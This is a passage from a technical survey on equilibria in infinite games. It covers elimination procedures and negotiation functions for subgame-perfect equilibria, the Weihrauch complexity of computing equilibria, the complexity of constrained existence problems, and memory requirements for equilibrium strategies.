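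To state the rule, let λ(h) be the payoff that the owner of h demands there. A play q through h survives from h if, at every history g along q from h onward, q pays the owner of g at least λ(g). Initially every demand is −∞, so every play survives. A round computes new demands from an auxiliary game, which Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2022), in *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games*, describe as a contest between two new players, Prover and Challenger. For a history h with owner i, it goes as follows:

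1. Prover names a play that survives from h.
2. Challenger either accepts it, which ends the game, or picks a history g along it, from h onward, that i owns, and makes a different choice c there.
3. In the second case, Prover names a play that survives from the history gc, and Challenger again accepts or departs from it at a later history that i owns.

If Challenger accepts, the result is the last play Prover named. If Challenger departs forever, the result is the infinite play that these departures trace out. Challenger tries to maximize i's payoff from the result, and Prover tries to minimize it. If Prover has no play to name, Challenger gets +∞. The new demand λ′(h) is the highest payoff that Challenger can force.

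The elimination rule is then:

delete q from the plays that survive from h if, at some history g along q from h onward, q pays the owner of g less than λ′(g).

Demands never fall, because Prover has fewer and fewer plays to choose from. If the process has not stopped after infinitely many rounds, we give each history the supremum of its demands so far and continue. Payoffs take finitely many values, so each demand can rise only finitely many times. Since there are countably many histories, the process stops after countably many rounds, possibly beyond the first infinite ordinal.

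In the three-player game, the first round deletes deadlock after a refusal, because players 1 and 3 can each secure a concession by giving in. In the second round, if player 2 refuses the proposal, Prover can name only plays that end in a concession. A concession is player 2's favourite outcome, so player 2 demands it, and the second round deletes "deal".

### Why the survivors are the SPE plays

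No round deletes the play of an SPE. Let s be an SPE, and suppose that the plays it induces from all histories have survived so far. In the auxiliary game at h, Prover can always name the play that s induces from the current history. Whatever Challenger does, i could reach the resulting play by deviating alone from s, so it gives i no higher payoff than s does from h. The new demand at h is therefore at most i's payoff under s from h, and the plays of s survive another round.

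Conversely, suppose the process has stopped and some play still survives from the start. Then every history has a surviving play. If some history had none, the demand at the history just before it would be +∞, because Challenger could move from there to the history with no surviving play. The earlier history would then have no surviving play either. Repeating this argument back to the start would show that no play survives from there, which contradicts the assumption.

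We can now build an SPE that produces any surviving play q. If player i leaves q at g, the players follow the plays that Prover would name to hold i to λ(g), which is at most i's payoff from q. One of these plays may give i less than λ(g), and i might then gain by leaving it. So whenever i leaves a play at a history with a lower demand, the players switch to Prover's strategy for that history. Demands take finitely many values, so the players switch only finitely often. They then keep following the last strategy, and i gains nothing. If another player leaves the current play, the players start the same procedure against that player.

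With infinitely many payoff values, a surviving play need not be an SPE play. According to Brice, the original work shows that the survivors then include every SPE play and that each survivor is the play of an ε-SPE for every ε > 0. Suppose player 1 can take 0 or let player 2 name a whole number n ≥ 1, in which case player 1 gets 1/n. Player 2 always gets 0. Challenger cannot force any fixed positive payoff for player 1, so the demand at the start is 0, and the play in which player 1 takes 0 survives. It is an ε-SPE play, because player 2 can plan to name a number larger than 1/ε. But it is not an SPE play, because player 1 would prefer 1/n to 0 for any n player 2 plans to name.

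### The stopping game, round by round

The subgames at all live histories where player a moves are copies of each other, so these histories have the same demand. The same is true for player b. Player a's payoffs from the outcomes y, z and x are −1, −2 and 0. Player b's are 2, 1 and 0 in version 1, and 2, −1 and 0 in version 2.

| Version and round | a's demand | b's demand | Outcomes left at a's turn | Outcomes left at b's turn |
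|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, round 1 | −1 | 1 | y | y, and z if b stops at once |
| Version 1, round 2 | −1 | 2 | y | y |
| Version 1, round 3 | 0 | 2 | none | none |
| Version 2, round 1 | −1 | 0 | x, y | x, y |
| Version 2, round 2 | 0 | 0 | x | x |
| Version 2, round 3 | 0 | 0 | x | x |

The first round applies the Nash test in every subgame. In version 1, a can secure −1 by stopping, and b can secure 1. The test therefore removes x, which gives b too little, and every play in which b stops after one of a's turns. If b moves first in a subgame and stops at once, that play remains because a has had no turn.

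In round 2, Prover can name this immediate stop to keep b's payoff at 1. Challenger replies by making b continue. It is then a's turn, and only plays with outcome y survive there, so b gets 2. Since b now demands 2, b's last remaining stop is eliminated.

In round 3, Prover must name a play in which player a eventually stops. Challenger makes her continue instead, Prover names another play in which she stops later, and this repeats. If Challenger accepts after any finite number of departures, player a gets −1, as she would have without departing. If Challenger never accepts, nobody ever stops, and she gets 0. Her demand therefore rises to 0. No surviving play gives her 0, so y disappears too, and Version 1 has no SPE.

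In version 2, b can secure 0 by never stopping, so round 1 removes z everywhere and leaves x. In round 2, Challenger again gets 0 for a by departing forever, which removes y. Prover can still name x, which gives both players what they demand, so the process stops.

In both versions, y disappears only because a may deviate infinitely often. If the rules required Challenger to accept eventually, player a's demand would stay at −1, and the process would end with y in version 1 and with x and y in version 2. These are the outcomes of the weak SPEs found earlier.

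### The negotiation function

When the players move along the edges of a finite graph and payoffs are prefix-independent, two histories that end at the same vertex lead to the same subgame. We can then attach demands to the finitely many vertices instead of the infinitely many histories. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard call such an assignment λ of numbers to vertices a requirement. A play meets λ if, for every vertex v it visits, the player who controls v gets a payoff of at least λ(v).

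Let player i control the vertex v. A joint strategy of the other players from v is λ-rational if i has some strategy with which the play from every history compatible with the joint strategy meets λ. The punishers may therefore assume that i will eventually return to the plan, and on that assumption everybody, i included, gets what they demand. The negotiation function turns λ into a new requirement:

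nego(λ)(v) = inf sup fᵢ(p),

where the infimum is over the λ-rational joint strategies from v, the supremum is over i's strategies, and p is the resulting play. If there is no λ-rational joint strategy, the value is +∞. Computing nego(λ)(v) amounts to solving the contest between Prover and Challenger that starts at v.

The function never lowers a demand, and raising the input demands never lowers the output demands. By a theorem of Tarski, such a function has a least fixed point λ*, the smallest requirement that it leaves unchanged. Brice and colleagues prove that the SPE plays are exactly the plays that meet λ*, provided that the infimum is attained whenever a λ-rational joint strategy exists. The infimum is attained in mean-payoff games, where a payoff is the long-run average of the rewards along the play, but not in the example with the payoffs 1/n.

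The requirement +∞ at every vertex is also a fixed point, but no play meets it. Every fixed point is at least as demanding as λ*, so a play that meets any fixed point also meets λ*. Finding one fixed point that a play meets is therefore enough to show that the play is an SPE play.

Brice's game with three positions in a row shows how the function excludes a bad equilibrium. Both players get 1 only if both move on.

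| | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demands | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| After one application | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two applications | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At first the second player may stay at the second position forever, so the first player can secure only 0. After one application, the second player demands 1 there and so can no longer stay forever. The first player can then secure 1 by moving on, and another application changes nothing. Staying at the first position forever is a Nash equilibrium play because it meets the demands in the middle row, but it does not meet those in the last row.

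### When punishments must grow longer

Sometimes one application gives the fixed point, so every Nash play is an SPE play, although the threats that support it have to change. Brice and colleagues illustrate this with a mean-payoff game on two vertices. Player 1 controls u and player 2 controls w. The player to move either stays or crosses to the other vertex. Staying gives that player 0 and the other player 1, while crossing gives both 2.

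A player who crosses whenever possible gets at least 1 on average, since the opponent can only stay, which gives the player 1, or cross back, which gives the player 2. A player cannot guarantee more than 1, because the opponent might stay forever. After one application, the demand at each vertex is therefore 1.

In one play, player 1 stays twice at u and then crosses, player 2 immediately crosses back, and the cycle repeats. Player 1 averages 1 and player 2 averages 3/2, so the play meets these demands. To stop player 1 from crossing early, player 2 could threaten to stay at w forever. This threat would support a Nash equilibrium, but player 2 would get 0 by carrying it out, less than the 1 that player 2 demands.

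Player 2 can instead stay at w for N turns and then return to the original play. This punishment does not affect player 2's long-run average if player 1 then cooperates. But if N is fixed, player 1 can cross early every time and get an average of (N + 4)/(N + 2), which is 1.02 when N = 98. Player 2 must lengthen the punishment each time player 1 crosses early, so that player 1's average falls back towards 1. Players can use these growing punishments to enforce any play that gives both at least 1, so the demands are a fixed point. The strategies need unlimited memory to keep track of how long the next punishment should be.

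In other games, no finite number of applications reaches the fixed point. Brice and colleagues construct a mean-payoff game in which, if one of two players demands t, the others can hold the second player's payoff down to 1 + t/2 but no lower, and vice versa. The demands start at 1 and rise to 3/2, 7/4, 15/8 and so on, reaching 2 only in the limit.

The same method describes approximate equilibria. Brice and colleagues call λ an ε-fixed point if one application changes no demand by more than ε. They prove that the plays of ε-SPEs are those that meet the least ε-fixed point, under the same condition on the infimum. In version 1 of the stopping game with ε = 1, the demands of the least ε-fixed point before anybody stops are −2 for a and 0 for b. Every play meets them, which fits the earlier observation that no player of version 1 can gain more than 1 by deviating alone.

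### The weak negotiation function

Weak SPEs need a simpler function, because it is enough to test one deviation at a time. Brice therefore defines the weak negotiation function, which assigns to a vertex v of player i the payoff

wnego(λ)(v) = max inf fᵢ(vp),

where the maximum is over the edges from v to a vertex w, and the infimum is over the plays p from w that meet λ. Player i makes one choice, and the others then select the worst remaining play for i. Unlike Challenger, player i cannot depart again.

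We can apply this function to the stopping game by labelling a's and b's turns as before:

- In version 1 the demands of a and b are −1 and 1 after one application, and −1 and 2 after the second. They then stay the same. If a continues, the only plays left still have outcome y, so continuing once gains her nothing. Only y meets the final demands.
- In version 2 the demands are −1 and −1 after one application, and −1 and 0 from the second on. Both x and y meet them.

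Brice proves that every weak SPE play is consistent with some fixed point of the weak negotiation function. The converse holds if the worst remaining play always exists. The payoffs need only be prefix-linear, meaning that adding the same history in front of two plays never changes which one a player prefers. Discounted sums qualify, although they are not prefix-independent.

The weak negotiation function can lower a demand. Suppose a player demands 1 at a vertex whose only edge leads to a vertex from which every play gives that player a payoff of 0 and meets all the demands from then on. The weak negotiation function replaces the demand of 1 with 0, while the negotiation function replaces it with +∞, because no play from the first vertex meets the demand. However, applying the weak function repeatedly, starting from no demands, never lowers a demand.

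Brice also uses the function to give a short new proof that every mean-payoff game has a weak SPE. Brice draws an arrow from each vertex to a neighbour whose worst remaining play is best for the player in control. After each application of the function, Brice redraws an arrow only if its target is no longer among the best, and shows that following the arrows from any vertex always gives a play that meets the current demands. So no demand can become infinite, and a play that meets the least fixed point exists from every vertex.

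It is still unknown whether every mean-payoff game has an ε-SPE for every ε > 0 if the players may randomise. In the known examples without an SPE, a small probability of punishment is enough to deter endless deviation, as when b occasionally stops in version 1. Brice suggests that a similar proof might settle the question, using a third version of the negotiation function that allows for such small probabilities.

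## How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

Many of the existence proofs so far contain steps that no program could carry out, such as deciding at every history which side can force a win. Le Roux and Pauly take up the view that a solution concept is convincing only if the players could compute it, at least jointly. They allow that the players might have a device more powerful than a computer, or might use a process that slowly converges to an equilibrium. Even then, they argue, we should reject a concept that is too far from computable.

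One can object that computability is too weak a requirement, since a computer could in principle solve chess by backward induction but no player ever will. One can also object that it is too strong, because in an infinite game even a referee may be unable to compute the outcome. In the stopping game, for example, the outcome may still be x, y or z if nobody has stopped after a million turns. Anyone who insists on computable equilibria should perhaps reject infinite games altogether, and Le Roux and Pauly concede in a footnote that such games "could justifiably be deemed unrealistic anyway". Their results are of interest even to someone who rejects the argument, since they measure how much harder it is to find an SPE than a Nash equilibrium.

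### Comparing problems that no program solves

Suppose players have two choices at each turn. A program receives an infinite description of a game and must write a choice for every history. It reads and writes forever, and it cannot change anything it has written.

A problem f is Weihrauch reducible to a problem g if two programs can solve f with a single use of g:

1. The first program turns the given instance of f into an instance of g.
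2. Somebody supplies a solution to that instance. It may be any solution.
3. The second program turns this solution, together with the original instance, into a solution of f.

Two problems are equivalent if each is reducible to the other. Three problems serve as reference points, and no program solves any of them.

- *Path-finding:* given an infinite binary tree, find an infinite path. A program that sees the tree level by level cannot tell at a fork which branch goes on forever.
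- *The zero test:* given an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, decide whether it is all zeros. If a program answers "yes" after finitely many digits, the next digit may be a 1.
- *Taking a limit:* given a list of infinite sequences in which every position eventually settles, write down the final values. A program never knows whether a position will change again.

Taking a limit is equivalent to doing infinitely many zero tests at once. According to Le Roux and Pauly, the ability to take limits is also exactly the extra power that a computer could gain from certain solutions of general relativity.

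### Winning strategies

Suppose player a wins a win/lose game exactly when the play lies in a given closed set. The description of the game then includes a list of histories after which she has certainly lost. Le Roux and Pauly prove that finding a winning strategy for whichever player has one is equivalent to path-finding.

The problem is at least that hard because player a may be the only one who moves. If she wins by following an infinite path through a given tree, any winning strategy gives such a path.

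For the converse, we can change the payoffs so that b wants a's loss to appear on the list as early as possible and a wants to delay it. These payoffs are continuous, so an equilibrium exists, and it contains a winning strategy for the original game. For example, if x is a's only win in the stopping game, b can win by planning to stop at his thousandth turn, but this plan is not part of an equilibrium under the new payoffs because he could do better by stopping sooner. If a profile is not an equilibrium, we can detect a profitable deviation after finitely many steps. The equilibria are therefore the infinite paths through a binary tree of partial profiles, where we delete a branch as soon as we detect such a deviation.

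A reduction concerns a whole class of games, but even in a single game a player may have a winning strategy when no program can carry one out. Let player a choose 0 or 1 at every turn, with no opponent. She loses if, for some n, program number n halts on input n and outputs her n-th choice. Any loss shows up after finitely many steps, so her winning set is closed. She wins by making each n-th choice differ from the output of program n on input n whenever there is one. No program can compute winning choices, because if program number e did, it would output her e-th choice on input e, and she would lose.

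Deciding who wins a game of this kind takes only one zero test. If player b can force a's loss, b can do so within some fixed number of turns, and a program can search for that number.

The problem is harder one level up the difference hierarchy, where winning sets have the form "one open set minus another". Player a must reach one of a list of histories and then avoid certain others. She should aim only for histories from which she can win the closed game that follows, and identifying them takes a zero test for each history on the list. With infinitely many histories, this amounts to taking a limit. Path-finding then completes the strategy. Le Roux and Pauly prove that no weaker method suffices, and that the problem is equivalent to the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which asks for a limit point of a bounded sequence.

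Each further finite level adds another limit to the computation. Deciding who won a completed play is much easier and takes at most n zero tests at level n, one for each open set in the definition. Le Roux and Pauly think this gap in difficulty casts doubt on winning strategies and Nash equilibria as solution concepts for infinite games.

### The extra cost of subgame perfection

Consider antagonistic games with finitely many outcomes and linear preferences. Suppose that, for each player and each outcome, the plays that are at least as good for that player as that outcome form an open or closed set.

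Finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game takes path-finding and finitely many zero tests, all in parallel. The upper bound follows from the short existence proof for antagonistic games. For each of the finitely many upper sets of outcomes, one zero test determines whether a player can enforce it, and path-finding produces the strategy.

To show that the zero tests are unavoidable, Le Roux and Pauly combine several win/lose games into one. Player a first lists the games she claims she can win, and b picks one from the list for them to play. If the list has k games, a gets k for winning and −k for losing, and an empty list gives 0. Suppose she can win two of three games. Listing both gives her 2, and listing only one of them gives 1. If she lists all three, b picks the one she cannot win and she gets −3. In every Nash equilibrium her list therefore contains exactly the games she can win, so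 the results of all the zero tests can be read from the equilibrium.

Computing an SPE of the same kind of game takes a full limit. The upper bound again comes from the existence proof, where the questions above must now be answered at every history instead of only once. A simplified form of Le Roux and Pauly's lower bound shows where the extra difficulty arises. Suppose we are given infinitely many sequences and want to test whether each is all zeros. Player a may continue or cash in at each turn, and b never moves. If a cashes in at turn n, she chooses between a sure payoff of 1/2 and a bet on the n-th sequence, which pays 1 if the sequence is all zeros and 0 otherwise. If she never cashes in, she gets 1.

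A Nash equilibrium of this game is easy to compute. Player a continues forever and gets her best payoff, so it doesn't matter what she plans to do after cashing in. In an SPE, though, she must take the n-th bet exactly when the n-th sequence is all zeros. Her strategy therefore determines, for each of infinitely many sequences, whether it is all zeros, even though play never reaches any of these bets.

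The SPE problem is strictly harder than the Nash problem. A program that may change its mind finitely often can perform finitely many zero tests, and path-finding combined with finitely many changes of mind is known to be strictly easier than taking a limit. The betting game also shows this. Let the n-th sequence contain a 1 exactly if program n halts. Every SPE then solves the halting problem. But every infinite tree that a program can generate has an infinite path too weak to solve the halting problem. Finitely many yes-or-no answers do not help, because they can be built into a program. So if finding an SPE were reducible to finding a Nash equilibrium, the betting game would have an SPE that does not solve the halting problem.

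Computing a Nash equilibrium can require more zero tests as the number of outcomes grows, but computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium already reaches its maximum difficulty with three outcomes.

For games with more than two players, finitely many outcomes and the same open and closed sets, Le Roux and Pauly show that finding a Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as in the antagonistic case and no harder than taking a limit. They do not determine where in this range the difficulty lies.

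Infinitely many choices per turn make even open and closed win/lose games much harder to solve. *Searching for an analogue of ATR in the Weihrauch lattice* (2018) studies the case in which we already know who wins. Finding a winning strategy is equivalent to finding a path in an infinitely branching tree, where the tree has at least one path in one version of the problem and exactly one in another. Neither version can be solved by taking a fixed finite number of limits.

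### Equilibria that meet given bounds

If the players move along the edges of a finite graph, the game has a finite description, and for many objectives a program can find an equilibrium. The question is then how much time and memory this takes. Games with ω-regular objectives always have an equilibrium, as Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026) point out in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*. Researchers therefore study the constrained existence problem, which is to decide whether some equilibrium keeps each player's payoff between a given lower and upper bound.

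A parity objective is the standard form of an ω-regular objective. It labels each vertex with a number, called a colour, and the player wins if the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. Brice gives the example of a delivery robot that serves a castle and an apartment block and prioritises the castle. Colour 0 marks a delivery to the castle, 1 the arrival of a parcel for the castle, 2 a delivery to the block and 3 the arrival of a parcel for the block. If castle parcels keep arriving, the robot must keep delivering them. Otherwise, if block parcels keep arriving, it must keep delivering those. A Büchi objective uses only the colours 0 and 1, and a co-Büchi objective only 1 and 2.

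The table shows the complexity of the constrained problem when players do not randomise. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, and in NP if a program can check a certificate for a "yes" answer in polynomial time. It is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using polynomial memory, however long that takes. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

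| Objective | Nash equilibrium | SPE |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | in P | in NP, open whether in P |
| Co-Büchi | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Parity | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Mean payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Reaching a target, or staying in a safe set | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

For parity and mean-payoff objectives, subgame perfection does not raise the complexity class. Brice's hardness proof for mean-payoff games applies to both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria. It starts from a logical formula made up of clauses, each containing several literals such as "x" or "not x". The game cycles through the clauses, and at each one a player called Solver picks a literal. Every variable x is also a player, who gets 0 for a move in which Solver picks "x" and 1 for any other. When Solver picks "not x", player x may leave for a final vertex and get 1 per move forever. If Solver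 regularly picks "x" and also picks "not x", player x averages less than 1 and gains by leaving. Solver must therefore be consistent in any equilibrium where nobody leaves, and such an equilibrium exists exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula.

Brice uses the negotiation function to show that the SPE problem for parity games is in NP. The certificate consists of a demand for each vertex, a play that meets the bounds and the demands, and punishments showing that the demands are a fixed point. All of these have short descriptions. In a graph with n vertices, we can replace any play with a path of at most n³ + n² vertices followed by a repeated cycle of at most n² vertices, without changing who wins or where a player could usefully deviate. Prover also needs to name only one play from each vertex. Before this proof, the best known algorithm took exponential time.

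In mean-payoff games, repeatedly applying the negotiation function may never reach the least fixed point, so the algorithm guesses a fixed point and checks it. This works because the least fixed point has a description of polynomial size. Allowing a tolerance of ε does not change the complexity.

The last row of the table is different partly because a target still counts if a player reached it long ago. The subgame at a vertex therefore depends on which players have already reached their targets, so with k players a vertex may have 2ᵏ different subgames. Parity and mean-payoff objectives are prefix-independent, so with them each vertex has only one subgame.

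The constrained problem can be hard even when payoffs are continuous, which guarantees that an SPE exists. Brice shows that with discounted sums it is at least as hard as the following problem, which nobody knows how to decide. Given rational numbers a, b, t and a discount factor β, is there an infinite sequence of a's and b's whose discounted sum is exactly t? To reduce this to the constrained problem, take a game in which one player picks a or b at every turn and a second player receives the discounted sum. The first player is indifferent, so every profile is an equilibrium. The bounds require the second player to get exactly t, so an equilibrium meets them exactly when such a sequence exists.

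Brice warns that complexity classes give only a partial view of practical difficulty, since people often use exponential-time algorithms successfully.

### How much the players must remember

A strategy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current vertex, and it has finite memory if a machine with finitely many states can carry it out. Games with ω-regular objectives always have an SPE in finite-memory strategies without randomisation. Alluwaym and colleagues ask when players can do without memory.

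In one example, six players in a circle pass a token to a neighbour at each turn. Every second player wants the token to leave their neighbourhood, which is their own position and the two next to it. The other three want it to stay in theirs. No deterministic memoryless strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium from every position. If all six choose the neighbour by coin toss, however, the token almost surely visits every position. The three players who want it to leave then win, and none of the others can prevent this alone.

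Alluwaym and colleagues prove that a memoryless randomised SPE exists if every player wants to reach a target, stay in a safe set, or satisfy a parity objective with colours 0, 1 and 2. Their algorithm finds one in polynomial time. It starts in a part of the graph that play cannot leave, and has the players there move at random unless one of them can secure a win by restricting his or her moves. It then works backward through the other vertices.

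For somewhat more complicated objectives, there may be no memoryless Nash equilibrium, even with randomisation. In one example, two players take turns choosing heads or tails forever. If each eventually settles on a side, player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If only one player settles, that player wins, and if neither does, both lose. A memoryless player either always chooses the same side or randomises forever, and in each combination a loser could win by settling on a suitable side. If the players can remember one move, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which player 1 copies player 2's last choice and player 2 chooses the opposite of player 1's. Both lose, but neither can win by deviating alone.

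Equilibrium strategies may need more memory if they must also meet payoff bounds. Main (2023), in *Arena-Independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games*, shows that for reachability, safety, shortest-path, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, we can replace any Nash equilibrium by one with finite memory, even on infinite graphs. Every player who won still wins, and no player's path to a target has a greater total weight. For the first three objectives, the amount of memory depends only on the number of players.

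In mean-payoff games, finite memory may not be enough for a Nash equilibrium or a subgame-perfect equilibrium that meets given payoff bounds. Suppose an indifferent third player controls both vertices of a graph. Staying at the first vertex gives player 1 a reward of 1, staying at the second gives player 2 a reward of 1, and moving between them gives no reward. The bounds require both players to average at least 1/2. With finite memory, play eventually repeats a cycle. If the cycle visits both vertices, some of its moves give no reward, so the two averages add up to less than 1. If it visits only one, one of the players averages 0. The third player can meet the bounds by staying one turn at each vertex, then two, then three, and so on, so that the share of moves spent crossing tends to 0.

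The threats in a Nash equilibrium of a mean-payoff game need no memory. To hold a deviator to the payoff he or she can guarantee, the other players can make choices that depend only on the current vertex. In an SPE, however, the threats may need unlimited memory, as the growing punishments in the previous section do.
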